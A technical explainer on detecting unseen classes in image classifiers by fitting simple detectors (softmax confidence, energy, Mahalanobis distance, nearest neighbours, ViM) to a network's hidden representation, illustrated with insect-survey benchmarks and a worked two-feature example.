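# Using a Supervised Classifier's Hidden Representation to Detect Unseen Classes

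## What does it mean to detect unseen classes with a trained classifier?

An image classifier learns a fixed set of classes from labelled examples and assigns each picture to one of them. Eventually, users will give it a picture of something outside that set. Unseen-class detection is the task of flagging such pictures so that the system does not mislabel them. A common approach reuses the list of numbers that a neural network classifier computes for each picture before choosing a class. A second, much simpler program can check whether those numbers resemble the ones that known classes produce.

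Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, ran into this problem when classifying stream insects. The US Environmental Protection Agency surveys the stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies in freshwater streams, and experts must identify each netted specimen to at least the level of genus, which is slow work. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) describes how his group trained a vision system on images of 54 taxonomic groups (taxa) that cover most of these insects in the Pacific Northwest. The system did well on new images of the same taxa, but real samples also contain leaves, twigs, worms and other bugs. These other bugs could belong to many species. In *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection*, Dietterich (2021) puts the number of freshwater insect species at about 76,000 worldwide and 1,200 in the United States.

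The system had no way to answer "none of these". Training had divided the space of all possible images into 54 regions, so every image fell into one of them, even an image of a twig. The group tried rejecting any image on which the classifier had low confidence, which gave an equal error rate of about 20%. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the system rejected about a fifth of the images of its own 54 taxa as novel and accepted about a fifth of the novel objects as members of those taxa. Dietterich dates the estimate to 2011 and judged the classifier unusable until somebody dealt with the novel classes.

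In *Automated processing and identification of benthic invertebrate samples* (2010), from the same project, Lytle, Martínez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a system called BugID on nine stonefly taxa, of which it identified 94.5% of images correctly. They then mixed in 349 images of ten other invertebrates. The equal error rate was between 20% and 23% in three repetitions. A stricter threshold removed 89.8% of the other invertebrates but also discarded 38.9% of the stoneflies. A specialist can identify rejected specimens by hand, but having to do so for almost two in five stoneflies means the system saves much less labour than its accuracy suggests.

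### From picture to probabilities

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The first layer takes in the pixels of an image. Early layers tend to respond to simple textures, and later ones to recognisable parts of objects. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network assigns a higher probability to the correct class of each training image.

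The layer just before the last is the penultimate layer, and its output for an image x is the representation, written z. In the network that Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, takes as his example, z has 1,024 entries, called features. Everything up to this point forms the encoder E, so that z = E(x). The final layer is simple by comparison. For each class k it holds one weight per feature, and it computes a weighted sum,

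ℓₖ = w₁ₖz₁ + w₂ₖz₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄,ₖz₁₀₂₄,

sometimes with a constant added. This raw score is the logit of class k. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one.

Suppose there are three classes and an image has logits of 5, 2 and 1. The softmax gives 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Logits of 3, 0 and −1 give the same percentages, because only the differences between logits matter. A picture that fits none of the classes well can therefore still get a confident answer if it fits one of them better than the rest. Rejecting low-confidence inputs is an old idea in machine learning, but as the survey *Learning and the Unknown* puts it, "uncertain is not unknown", so this method can miss such pictures.

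### The recipe

Reusing the representation takes three steps.

1. Train a classifier on the known classes in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze the network, meaning that its weights no longer change, then run the training images through it and keep the vector z of each.
3. Fit a detector to those vectors. The detector is a rule that gives any new vector a score for how far it departs from the known-class ones.

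*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) describes a typical detector, the Mahalanobis method, which computes the average vector of each known class and scores a new image by the distance from its vector to the nearest average, allowing for how widely the training vectors spread in each direction. Some detectors compute their score directly from the logits, without fitting anything to the training vectors.

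*Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (Garrepalli, 2022) defines the problem with K known classes and U unseen ones. The training and validation data contain only the K known classes, while the test data contain all K + U. The encoder computes the representation z once for each image, and both the final classification layer and the scoring rule use it. If the score reaches a threshold τ, the system declares the image unseen; otherwise the classifier names a known class. The system's designer has to choose τ without any examples of the unseen classes. One option is to set τ so that the system accepts a fixed share, such as 95%, of known-class images held back from training. Lytle and colleagues instead treated each of their nine stonefly taxa in turn as the unseen class. Each time, they fitted the model to the other eight and found the threshold that balanced the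 two errors, rejecting known taxa and accepting the unseen one. They then averaged the nine results.

Detecting unseen classes with a trained classifier is transfer learning, the reuse of what a network has learned on one task for another. The first task is to tell known classes from one another, and the second is to tell all of them from everything else. Transfer learning usually comes with some labelled examples of the second task, but here the detector gets examples of the known classes only.

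These detectors appeal to practitioners mostly because they are convenient. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) calls them post-hoc, meaning that they need no further training and can be added to an existing pipeline. Because they leave the classifier's weights unchanged, they don't affect its accuracy on the known classes. They also barely slow it down. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) timed a range of insect classifiers, including post-hoc detectors, and all of them processed between 170 and 180 images a second on one graphics card.

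Detecting unseen classes with a trained classifier also requires no examples of those classes. The obvious alternative is to add an "other" class and fill it with miscellaneous pictures, but Bendale and Boult (2016) point out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that no one can train on all possible unknown objects. A well-chosen sample of non-members can still help, as the insect results below show.

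### Neighbouring problems

Several research fields study versions of this task under different names. The closest match is open-set recognition, in which the system must classify inputs from known classes and flag inputs from unseen ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is broader because it covers any input from a different distribution than the training data. That includes both semantic shift (new classes) and covariate shift (familiar classes in an unfamiliar style or with added noise). In practice, many OOD experiments take their unseen classes from a separate dataset photographed under different conditions. Garrepalli suspected that this makes the task easier, since a detector can exploit the difference, but knew of no systematic comparison. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) tested methods from both fields on both kinds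 of benchmark and found that a method that does well on one usually does well on the other.

According to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), anomaly detection typically starts from normal examples without class labels and is used for tasks such as spotting fraud. Novelty detection is the least precisely defined of the terms, and many authors use it interchangeably with open-set recognition.

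### How to measure a detector

Suppose a detector scores 20 known-class images and 5 unseen-class images, with higher scores meaning more novel. The known images score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and the unseen images score 12.5, 16.5, 18.5, 22 and 25.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unseen image scores higher than a randomly chosen known one. With 20 known images and 5 unseen ones, there are 100 pairs. The unseen image at 12.5 scores higher than 12 of the known images, the next two score higher than 16 and 18 of them, and the last two each score higher than all 20. The unseen image therefore scores higher in 86 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

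FPR95 is the share of unseen images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the known ones. To accept 19 of the 20 known images, the detector must accept every score up to 19, which includes three of the five unseen images. FPR95 is therefore 60%, so the same detector looks much worse by this measure. With the threshold at 16, the detector wrongly rejects four of the 20 known images and wrongly accepts one of the five unseen ones, so its equal error rate is 20%. These toy figures are close to the real ones for BugID, whose AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.88.

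Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common unseen classes are, but their frequency matters a great deal in the field. Open-Insect, Chen and colleagues' benchmark of moth photographs, includes 197 images from Barro Colorado Island in Panama. These cover 133 species absent from the training data, 59 of them probably new to science. The matching test set of known species has 18,163 images. A threshold that accepts 95% of those still rejects about 900, so even if the detector caught every moth of an unseen species, a biologist looking through the rejects would find more than four moths of known species for each one. Tan and colleagues' method reaches an AUROC of 0.961 on the Panama images, but its area under the precision-recall curve, which does reflect rarity, is 0.388.

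Results also depend on how much the unseen classes resemble the known ones, which they do closely in near novelty and hardly at all in far novelty. Chen and colleagues' benchmark includes both. For Central America, the classifier learns 636 moth species, and the unseen images come from three sources: other moths from in and around the same region, many of them in the same genus as a known species; moths from Australia; and creatures that are not moths, mainly other insects and some arachnids. Tan and colleagues compared six post-hoc detectors on one shared classifier for this region. AUROC ranged from 0.795 to 0.927 on the local moths and from 0.955 to 0.974 on the non-moths. The choice of detector matters far more for near novelty, and all six did worse on the local moths than any of them did on the non-moths.

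Extra training data narrows the gap. When Tan and colleagues also trained the network on images of auxiliary moth species, which were in neither the known classes nor the test novelties, AUROC on local moths rose from 0.929 to 0.949. Their full method raised it to 0.958. Moth photographs and netted larvae are too different for these results to show progress on Dietterich's original 20%, but the problem clearly looks more tractable than it did in 2011.

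### From hand-made features to deep ones

Before deep learning, people chose the features. Dietterich and Guyer illustrate this approach with a table of iris measurements. In a plot of sepal length against petal length, the species setosa lies well away from versicolor and virginica because its petals are much shorter. A detector that measures distance or density relative to those two species will easily flag setosa. Statisticians and computer scientists developed many such outlier detectors, which work well when the features are few and meaningful.

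Anomaly detectors do not always work well. Dietterich's group fitted one, an isolation forest, to the letters A and B in a standard dataset and tested it on the rest of the alphabet. To miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs.

BugID also belongs to this period. Its features were SIFT descriptors. Each descriptor is a list of 128 numbers that summarises a small patch of an image and changes little with viewpoint or lighting. The rejection step assigned each patch to an entry in a "visual dictionary", counted how often each entry occurred, and used the counts to estimate the probability that the image showed any of the nine stoneflies. Lytle and colleagues explain that they kept this step separate from the classifier because classification relies on the parts that differ between taxa, while rejection needs the parts that the taxa share.

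Deep networks blurred that division because one network supplied the features for both jobs. Bendale and Boult took a network already trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and averaged its outputs for the correctly classified training images of each class. They then fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances from each average. Their method, OpenMax, uses the fit to estimate how likely a new image is to be an outlier, and moves probability from the known classes to an "unknown" class based on that estimate. They use "penultimate layer" to mean the layer that feeds the softmax, so its outputs are the logits, one step later than z.

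*Finding the Unknown* (Schultheiss, Käding and colleagues, 2017) used an earlier layer, two before the logits, and described each known class by which features were largest in its average vector. The network was trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, and was not retrained on the ImageNet classes that served as known and unseen. AUROC was about 0.72 with ten known and ten unseen classes and fell to about 0.55, barely above chance, with 500 of each. This is a hard test of features learned on other data, but it doesn't test the recipe above, which starts by training on the known classes. Schultheiss and colleagues expected such training to improve the results. The Mahalanobis method (Lee and colleagues, 2018) does train on the known classes, and it fits its detector to z.

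### Why it ought to fail

The distinction that Lytle and colleagues drew still applies. If counting tails were enough to tell two insects apart, a network trained on those two would not have to record anything else about them, and a third insect with the same number of tails as one of them would look the same to the network. Garrepalli notes that identifying which of k classes an image belongs to takes only log₂ k bits of information, rounded up. For 54 taxa that is six bits, or the answers to six yes-or-no questions, while the photograph has millions of pixels. One would expect training to discard the rest of the information, including whatever marks an unseen species as unseen. Detecting novelty seems to require a model of what known images look like in general, which a classifier never has to build.

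In 2021, Dietterich likewise concluded that judging novelty from a classifier's indecision "should not work", but noted with surprise that it works fairly well. In his 2024 talk, he reported AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.91 for a detector that uses only the largest logit. Chen and colleagues compared 38 methods on their moths and found that simple post-hoc scores remained hard to beat. But on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, two standard outlier detectors that Garrepalli applied to z did no better than guessing.

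The six-bit argument gives only the minimum information a network must keep in order to classify, not how much more it keeps in practice. Dietterich said in 2021 that he had no theory of why representations stay useful for detecting novelty. He tentatively suggested that large networks may keep the extra information by luck, because once a network classifies its training images almost perfectly, the error signal that drives training fades towards zero and little remains to remove that information.

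## How is a simple detector fitted to the hidden representation?

A detector can use what z retains about unseen classes only through a rule that its designer sets using known-class data alone. The standard rules differ in how much they estimate from that data. The maximum softmax probability needs no fitting, whereas a nearest-neighbour detector stores every training vector.

Suppose a network represents each image with two features and has learned two classes from equal numbers of images. The vectors of class 1 form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud around the mean (4, 0), and those of class 2 form one around (0, 4). Both clouds have identity covariance, meaning each feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the two vary independently. The final layer's weights are (1, 0) for class 1 and (0, 1) for class 2, so the two logits are the two features.

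Among four new images, A, at (3.5, 0.5), belongs to class 1, and the other three belong to unseen classes. B, at (1, 1), lies between the two clouds and close to the origin. C, at (7, 0), lies beyond class 1. D, at (1, 0), lies in the same direction as class 1 but much closer to the origin. Each score below uses the threshold that accepts 95% of known points.

### Scores computed from the logits

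The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability that the classifier gives to its preferred class:

MSP(z) = maxₖ exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ).

A low value suggests an unseen class. The classifier already computes this number, so the score needs no extra computation. *In or Out?* (2023), which sets out the standard scores in a common notation, describes it as the most popular baseline. In the example, A gets 95.3%, B 50%, C 99.9% and D 73.1%. The threshold is about 84%, so the detector flags B and D and accepts A and C, with C scoring higher than A. A point at (1, −2) lies more than three standard deviations from either mean, but it also gets 95.3% because its logits differ by 3, as A's do.

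The maximum logit leaves out the division:

MaxLogit(z) = maxₖ ℓₖ.

A scores 3.5, B and D score 1, and C scores 7, against a threshold of about 2.4. The point (1, −2) now scores 1, so this detector flags it. C still passes because the detector never flags a point for having a large logit.

The energy score combines the logits of all the classes:

Energy(z) = −T log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ/T),

where T is a temperature, set to 1 here. Known images should have low energy, so it is easier to compare the negative energy, which is 3.55 for A, 1.69 for B, 7.00 for C and 1.31 for D. The threshold is about 2.5 and the verdicts are the same as for the maximum logit. When one logit dominates, the two scores are almost equal. They differ on B, where the second class adds to the total. Resembling two classes equally makes B look slightly more familiar than D by energy, while by softmax probability it makes B look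 less familiar.

A short identity connects the three scores:

log MSP = (maximum logit) − (negative energy, at T = 1).

For A, this is 3.5 − 3.549 = −0.049, and e to that power is 0.953. Known images tend to have higher values of both terms, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the difference that a detector could use. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) illustrates this with one image from the known distribution and one photograph of a house number. The two images have softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, which are too close for any sensible threshold to separate, but their energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

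Energy can be skewed because a trained network may give some classes systematically larger logits than others, regardless of the evidence in a particular image. *TriScore* (2026) therefore subtracts each class's average logit, estimated on known data, before computing the energy. Two older variants also use statistics from the training set. KL-matching averages the softmax probabilities of each class's training images and measures how far a new image's probabilities are from the nearest average. ReAct caps every feature at a fixed value and then computes the energy from the capped vector. *In or Out?* sets the cap at the 99th percentile of training activations. In the example, the cap is about 6.05, which reduces C's larger logit from 7 to 6.05 and leaves C well inside the accepted range.

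### Length and direction

Leaving aside any added constant, a logit is the product of two lengths and the cosine of an angle:

ℓₖ = ‖wₖ‖ · ‖z‖ · cos θₖ,

where ‖·‖ stands for the length of a vector and θₖ is the angle between z and the weights of class k. Two further scores take this product apart.

The feature norm uses the length of z alone:

‖z‖ = √(z₁² + z₂² + …).

The feature norm is the length of the feature vector, so computing it requires no class means or weights. The lengths are 3.54 for A, 1.41 for B, 7 for C and 1 for D. With a threshold of about 2.5, the detector flags B and D and accepts C, as the logit scores do. It would also accept a vector such as (−4, 0), which has length 4, even if the network had never put a training image in that direction.

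Cosine similarity discards the length and keeps the direction:

Cosine(z) = maxₖ μₖ · z / (‖μₖ‖ ‖z‖),

where μₖ is the mean training vector of class k. The class means are all that the detector has to estimate. A scores 0.990 and B scores 0.707, because B lies at 45 degrees to both means. The threshold is about 0.87, or 29 degrees, so the detector flags B. But C and D lie exactly on the line from the origin through (4, 0). Both get a perfect 1 and look more typical of class 1 than A does. A variant that *In or Out?* calls relative cosine passes the similarities to all the class means through a softmax and takes the largest result. Since it starts from the same angles, it can't tell C from D either.

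### Distance to the nearest class mean

The Mahalanobis method uses both length and direction. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee et al. (2018) fit it in three steps.

1. Average the training vectors of each class to get its mean μₖ.
2. Subtract from every training vector the mean of its own class, pool what is left over from all the classes, and compute a single covariance matrix S. This matrix records how much each feature varies within a class and how each pair of features varies together.
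3. Score a new image by its squared distance to the nearest mean,

M(z) = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μₖ).

Multiplying by S⁻¹, the inverse of S, makes a deviation count for less in directions where known vectors vary a lot. In the example, S is the identity matrix, so M is the ordinary squared distance. A's score is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, B's is 3² + 1² = 10, and C's and D's are both 3² = 9. The threshold is about 6, so the detector accepts A and flags all three unseen points. If the first feature had a standard deviation of 3 within each class instead of 1, C's score would fall from 9 to 1 and the detector would accept it.

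The classes share one covariance matrix because estimating a separate one for each class would take many images per class. With 1,024 features, the matrix has 524,800 distinct entries, and a matrix estimated from one class alone has no inverse unless that class has at least 1,025 images. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) gives the same reason for sharing. Once S⁻¹ is available, scoring an image takes little computation. Adding a known class only requires computing its mean and updating S, so Lee and colleagues also use the method to add classes without retraining the network.

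Their theoretical argument for the Gaussian model starts from the softmax. Suppose that the vectors of each class really do follow a Gaussian distribution with a common covariance. In the example, the log-density of class 1 at z is then, up to a constant,

−½‖z − μ₁‖² = −½‖z‖² + 4z₁ − 8,

and for class 2 it is the same with z₂ in place of z₁. When a classifier compares the two, −½‖z‖² and −8 cancel. What remains is 4z₁ against 4z₂, two weighted sums of features that go through a softmax, which is just what the final layer of a neural network computes. The cancelled term −½‖z‖² makes no difference to which class wins, but it is the term that makes C improbable under both classes. The Mahalanobis distance keeps it.

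Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier, but a softmax classifier can also have classes that aren't Gaussian. Lee and colleagues say only that the features "might" follow a Gaussian distribution within each class. As evidence, they show that assigning images to the nearest mean by this distance is about as accurate as using the softmax. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied a statistical test of normality directly to each class's vectors and rejected the Gaussian model. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found networks that violate both the Gaussian and the shared-covariance assumptions, and proposed scaling every vector to length 1 before fitting.

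The original method also had two extra steps, which account for much of its reported performance. The first changes every pixel of the new image slightly, in the direction that brings the image's vector closer to the nearest class mean, before scoring it. The second computes the distance at many layers and takes a weighted average, with weights fitted by logistic regression on validation samples. Lee and colleagues measured how much each step adds for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using images of house numbers as the novel inputs. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, the plain distance detected 54.5% of the house numbers. The first step alone raised this to 92.3%, the second alone to 91.5%, and both together to 96.4%. Müller and Hein note that researchers have since moved to using only the features just before the logits.

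### One Gaussian for all the classes

To compute the shared covariance matrix S, one subtracts from each example the mean of its own class. Subtracting the overall mean instead gives the covariance of the whole training set, which also includes the distances between classes. The two are easy to confuse, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that they are not the same.

In the example, the overall mean is (2, 2). The variance is 9 along the diagonal that joins the two class means and still 1 across it, so a single Gaussian fitted to both classes together is a long ellipse centred in the empty space between them. B is close to that centre. Its squared distance is 2, the average for known data, so B passes. D also passes, because its squared distance of 4.6 is below the threshold of about 5. Of the unseen points, this detector flags only C, at 7.2.

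A single Gaussian can still be useful when the features don't form separate clusters. *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) fits one to the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer, because the distribution of these values had a single peak on known data. The method adds a constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix to make its inverse stable. A larger constant makes the Mahalanobis distance behave more like Euclidean distance, and a value of 1 worked across the paper's datasets. The method combines the Mahalanobis distance with a nearest-neighbour distance computed on z. Fitting the single Gaussian to z took more computing time and brought no improvement.

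The relative Mahalanobis distance turns the single Gaussian to a different use. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) subtracts the distance under the overall Gaussian from the distance to the nearest class:

R(z) = M(z) − (z − μ₀)ᵀ S₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀),

where μ₀ and S₀ are the mean and covariance of the whole training set. The extra cost is one more mean and one more matrix. Directions in which the classes don't differ contribute equally to both distances and drop out, so the score concentrates on the directions that separate the classes. This should help with near novelty, and on a genomics benchmark it raised AUROC by up to 15 percentage points.

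Subtraction can also remove useful evidence. In the example, R is 0 for A, 8 for B, 1.8 for C and 4.4 for D, and the threshold is about 2.8. The detector flags B and D but now accepts C. C is far from class 1 but also far from the data as a whole, and the second distance offsets most of the first. A point at (14, 10) is shifted from (4, 0) by 10 units in each feature, a direction in which the two classes do not differ. It scores −0.9, so the detector rates it as more familiar than A.

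### Distance to individual training images

A nearest-neighbour detector avoids assuming any particular shape for the classes. The version by Sun and colleagues divides every training vector by its length and stores the result. It scales a new vector in the same way, computes its distance to all the stored ones, sorts these distances and takes the k-th smallest:

rₖ(z) = distance from z/‖z‖ to its k-th nearest stored vector.

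The only parameter to choose is k, which should grow with the dataset. Sun and colleagues used 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, and *In or Out?* uses 1,000 for ImageNet, as they suggested. The drawback is that the detector needs a lot of memory. For CIFAR-10, it stores the 512 features their network produces for each of the 50,000 training images, which is 25.6 million numbers. The Mahalanobis method stores fewer than 140,000 for the same network. Search time is less of a problem, since approximate search software can find neighbours among billions of vectors in milliseconds.

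In the example, scaling makes the detector miss C and D. Without scaling, and with plenty of training data, the k-th neighbour of B, C or D is about eight times as far away as the k-th neighbour of A, so the detector flags all three. With scaling, C and D both move to (1, 0), in the middle of the directions that class 1 occupies, and the detector accepts them for the same reason that cosine similarity does. Sun and colleagues, however, found that nearest-neighbour distance works poorly on the raw vectors of an ordinary classifier, and they made scaling a key part of their method. The example's tidy clouds do not reproduce the problem, whatever it is, with the raw vectors of real networks.

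Storing training vectors creates another problem because some training images are atypical. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* that extreme training vectors can lie closer to images from unseen classes that resemble the known ones than to ordinary images from known classes. For each feature, they measure how far training values usually fall from the average, then move any stored value beyond a chosen percentile back to that limit.

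General-purpose outlier detectors can use the same vectors. An isolation forest builds many trees, each of which splits the training vectors at random values of randomly chosen features until every vector is on its own. It gives a new vector a high anomaly score if, on average across the trees, few splits are enough to isolate it. Garrepalli grew a separate forest for each known class and took the lowest of their scores. The local outlier factor compares a vector's average distance to its k nearest neighbours with those neighbours' average distance to their own, so a high value means the vector is more isolated than its neighbours. Garrepalli fitted this detector to all the classes together. These are the two detectors that did no better than guessing on CIFAR-100.

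### What lies outside the main subspace

A classifier's logits cannot reflect everything in z. With 1,024 features and 54 classes, z can change in at least 970 independent directions without changing any logit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced virtual-logit matching in *ViM* to recover some of this lost information. The method assumes that known vectors lie close to a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than z, and treats any departure from that subspace as evidence of novelty.

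1. Move the origin to a point from which the logits need no added constant. If W holds the final layer's weights and b its constants, this point is −(Wᵀ)⁺b, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse.
2. Find the directions along which the training vectors extend furthest from the new origin, and keep the first D of them. Together they span the principal subspace.
3. For any vector, compute the residual r(z), the length of the part of z perpendicular to that subspace.
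4. Divide the average maximum logit of the training images by their average residual to get a constant α. The product ℓ₀ = α · r(z) then has the same scale as a real logit.
5. Add this "virtual" logit to the others and apply the softmax. The probability of the virtual class is the score:

ViM(z) = exp(ℓ₀) / (exp(ℓ₀) + Σₖ exp(ℓₖ)).

Ranking images by this probability gives the same order as ranking them by α · r(z) plus the energy. A large residual and small logits both make the detector more likely to label an image as unseen. Scoring takes about as much computation as running the final layer once more. The user has to choose D by hand, and *In or Out?* uses 1,000 when z has 2,048 or more features and 512 for most smaller vectors.

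Two features and two classes leave no room for a residual, so suppose z also has many further features, all with weight 0 in both logits, whose combined length is about 1 for every known image. The maximum logit averages 4, so α is 4. A then gets a ViM score of 61%, against a threshold of about 82%. An unseen image with the same logits as A but a residual of 2 would be accepted by every score based only on the logits, while ViM gives it 99% and rejects it. If B, C and D have residuals of 1 like the known images, they get 91%, 5% and 94%. C is still accepted, and would be unless its residual were more than twice the normal size.

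Wang and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence because neither was enough alone. The residual does not reflect which known class an image resembles, and they attribute its weaker results on the finely divided species of the iNaturalist dataset to this. Related scores use proportions instead of absolute lengths. One of them, NeCo, measures the share of the vector's length that lies inside the principal subspace. It builds on neural collapse, the tendency of each class's vectors to converge to a single point late in training.

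### Setting the threshold

All these scores need a threshold, and designers usually choose the one that accepts 95% of held-back known-class images. With 1,000 such images, it rejects the 50 that score as most novel. Sun and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Müller and Hein all describe a version of this rule. The held-back images must not have been used to train the network or fit the detector. Training images tend to lie closer to their class means than new images do, partly because they helped to determine those means, so a threshold based on them would reject too many known-class images once the detector is in use.

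The procedure controls how often the detector rejects known images, provided that future known images come from the same distribution as the held-back ones. The true acceptance rate will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of 95% with 1,000 held-back images, and within about 4.4 points with 100. This holds even if the score rests on a false assumption, because the threshold is set from the scores of known images. For example, fitting a Gaussian to vectors that aren't Gaussian may make the detector accept more images from unseen classes, but it won't increase the overall share of known images rejected.

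The 95% acceptance rate is an average over the known classes, and the rate for a single class can be much lower. Suppose that class 1 in the example has a variance of 0.5 in each feature and class 2 has a variance of 1.5. The shared covariance matrix is still the identity, since it averages the two. A threshold that accepts 95% of all known points then rejects only 0.1% of class 1 but 9.9% of class 2. In an insect survey, the detector could often reject images of one variable species even though the overall acceptance rate is close to 95%. Separate thresholds would fix this, but each class would need enough held-back images. The 95% rate also no longer holds if a change of camera or season alters how the known classes look.

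The threshold guarantees nothing about unseen classes, because the held-back data can't be used to work out how many of their images the detector will accept. If B and C were the centres of two unseen classes, each as widely spread as the known ones, the Mahalanobis detector with its threshold of 6 would accept about 37% of the class around B and 23% of the class around C. B is farther from its nearest known mean than C is, but it has a known class on either side, so its images can fall within the range of either one.

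### Where unseen classes must lie

Each score relies on an assumption about where unseen classes will lie in the hidden representation. For each detector, the table lists which of the example's three unseen points it accepts and the assumption that explains this result.

| Score | Unseen points accepted | Where unseen classes must lie for the score to work |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | C | Near a boundary between known classes |
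| Maximum logit, energy | C | Where every class has a small logit |
| Feature norm | C | Closer to the origin than known classes |
| Cosine, k-nearest neighbours on scaled vectors | C, D | In directions that no known class occupies |
| Class-wise Mahalanobis | none | Outside every known cloud, if all the clouds have the same shape |
| k-nearest neighbours on raw vectors | none | Wherever training vectors are sparse |
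| One Gaussian for all classes | B, D | Outside the region that the known classes span together |
| Relative Mahalanobis | C | Between the known classes, in the directions that separate them |
| ViM | C, if its residual is normal | Outside the main subspace, or where logits are small |

The class-wise Mahalanobis distance's error-free result is weak evidence in its favor, because the example consists of exactly the clouds that it assumes. On real networks, the ranking of the scores varies. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the best family of scores depends on the geometry of the trained representation. The choice also depends on what kind of mistake is likely. If unseen classes mostly give short vectors, the simple logit scores' inability to detect C matters little,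 and they don't require estimating half a million covariances.

None of these detectors can catch an unseen class whose vectors fall inside a known class's cloud. A fifth image at exactly (4, 0) would pass every test in the table, whatever it showed. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* by training a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showing it dogs. The training task had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the vectors for the two classes largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Li and colleagues conclude that such errors are irreducible, because these scores measure only whether a vector is unusual or a prediction uncertain, and an image from an unseen class can produce an ordinary vector and a confident prediction.

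## Do unseen classes lie closer to the origin?

Several scores, especially the feature norm, rely on images from unseen classes giving shorter vectors than images from known classes. This usually holds in small networks trained on CIFAR-10, but in many of the larger networks trained on ImageNet, unseen classes often give longer vectors.

Researchers describe the position of unseen classes in three ways that are easy to confuse. Some say that unseen classes lie close to the origin, where every feature is zero, which means they have a small feature norm. Others say they lie close to the average of all known representations. Still others say they cluster around a different point, which researchers must find by experiment. A network can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

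### Why the origin and the average differ

Many networks, including standard ResNets, apply a function called ReLU just before they produce z. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so no feature can be negative, and values from different images cannot cancel out when they are averaged. The average vector therefore lies away from the origin. If z has 1,024 features that each average 0.5, the average vector has a length of 0.5 × √1,024 = 16.

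In the two-feature example from the previous section, the class means are (4, 0) and (0, 4), so their average is (2, 2). Image A, which belongs to class 1, is 3.54 from the origin and 2.12 from the average. Image D, from an unseen class, is much closer to the origin, at 1, but slightly farther from the average, at 2.24.

An image exactly at the average has a shorter vector than a typical known image, with a length of 2.83 in the example, compared with 4 for the class means. The gap depends on how much the known classes have in common. If 100 class means have the same length and are all at right angles to one another, their average is only a tenth as long as they are. If instead all 100 share a component of length 10, and each adds its own component of length 3 at right angles to everything else, the class means have a length of 10.4 and their average has a length of 10. Even if such a network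 put every unseen image at the average, their vectors would be only 4% shorter than the class means.

*Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023) uses neural collapse to argue that unseen classes should lie nearer the origin than known classes. In neural collapse, which occurs late in training, the class means approach equal distances from their overall average and equal angles around it. The paper reasons that training pushes known classes outwards into this arrangement but gives unseen classes no such push. Because the arrangement is centred on the average, the argument predicts a clearly smaller feature norm for unseen classes only if the average lies close to the origin.

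### What two-dimensional plots can show

Dietterich and Guyer show three plots in which images from unseen classes lie near the middle. The plots come from different networks and use different methods to reduce hundreds of features to two dimensions: t-SNE, UMAP and principal component analysis (PCA).

t-SNE and UMAP try to keep neighbouring points together, and in their usual form they use only the distances between points. Adding the same vector to every representation would change the feature norms but none of those distances, so the plot would look the same. It therefore cannot show where the origin is. Both methods also distort long distances, which means that the middle of the plot need not be the average either. PCA keeps real directions from the original space, but it normally subtracts the average first. The zero point of a PCA plot is then the average, and the plot omits all but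 two directions.

Dietterich and Guyer also counted active features, those with a value above a chosen threshold, which is more informative because it uses the values themselves. With six CIFAR-10 classes known and four unseen, images from known classes averaged about 10 features with a value above 1, while images from unseen classes averaged about 6. Images from known classes had more active features at every threshold except the lowest.

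### Measurements on CIFAR-10

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained VGG32, a small network, on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and kept the other four as unseen. One version had the usual 128 features. Another had only two, so a plot shows the whole representation with the origin in its true place. Throughout training, they averaged the feature norms of the test images separately for known and unseen classes. The two averages started out about equal, but in both versions the average for known classes then grew much more.

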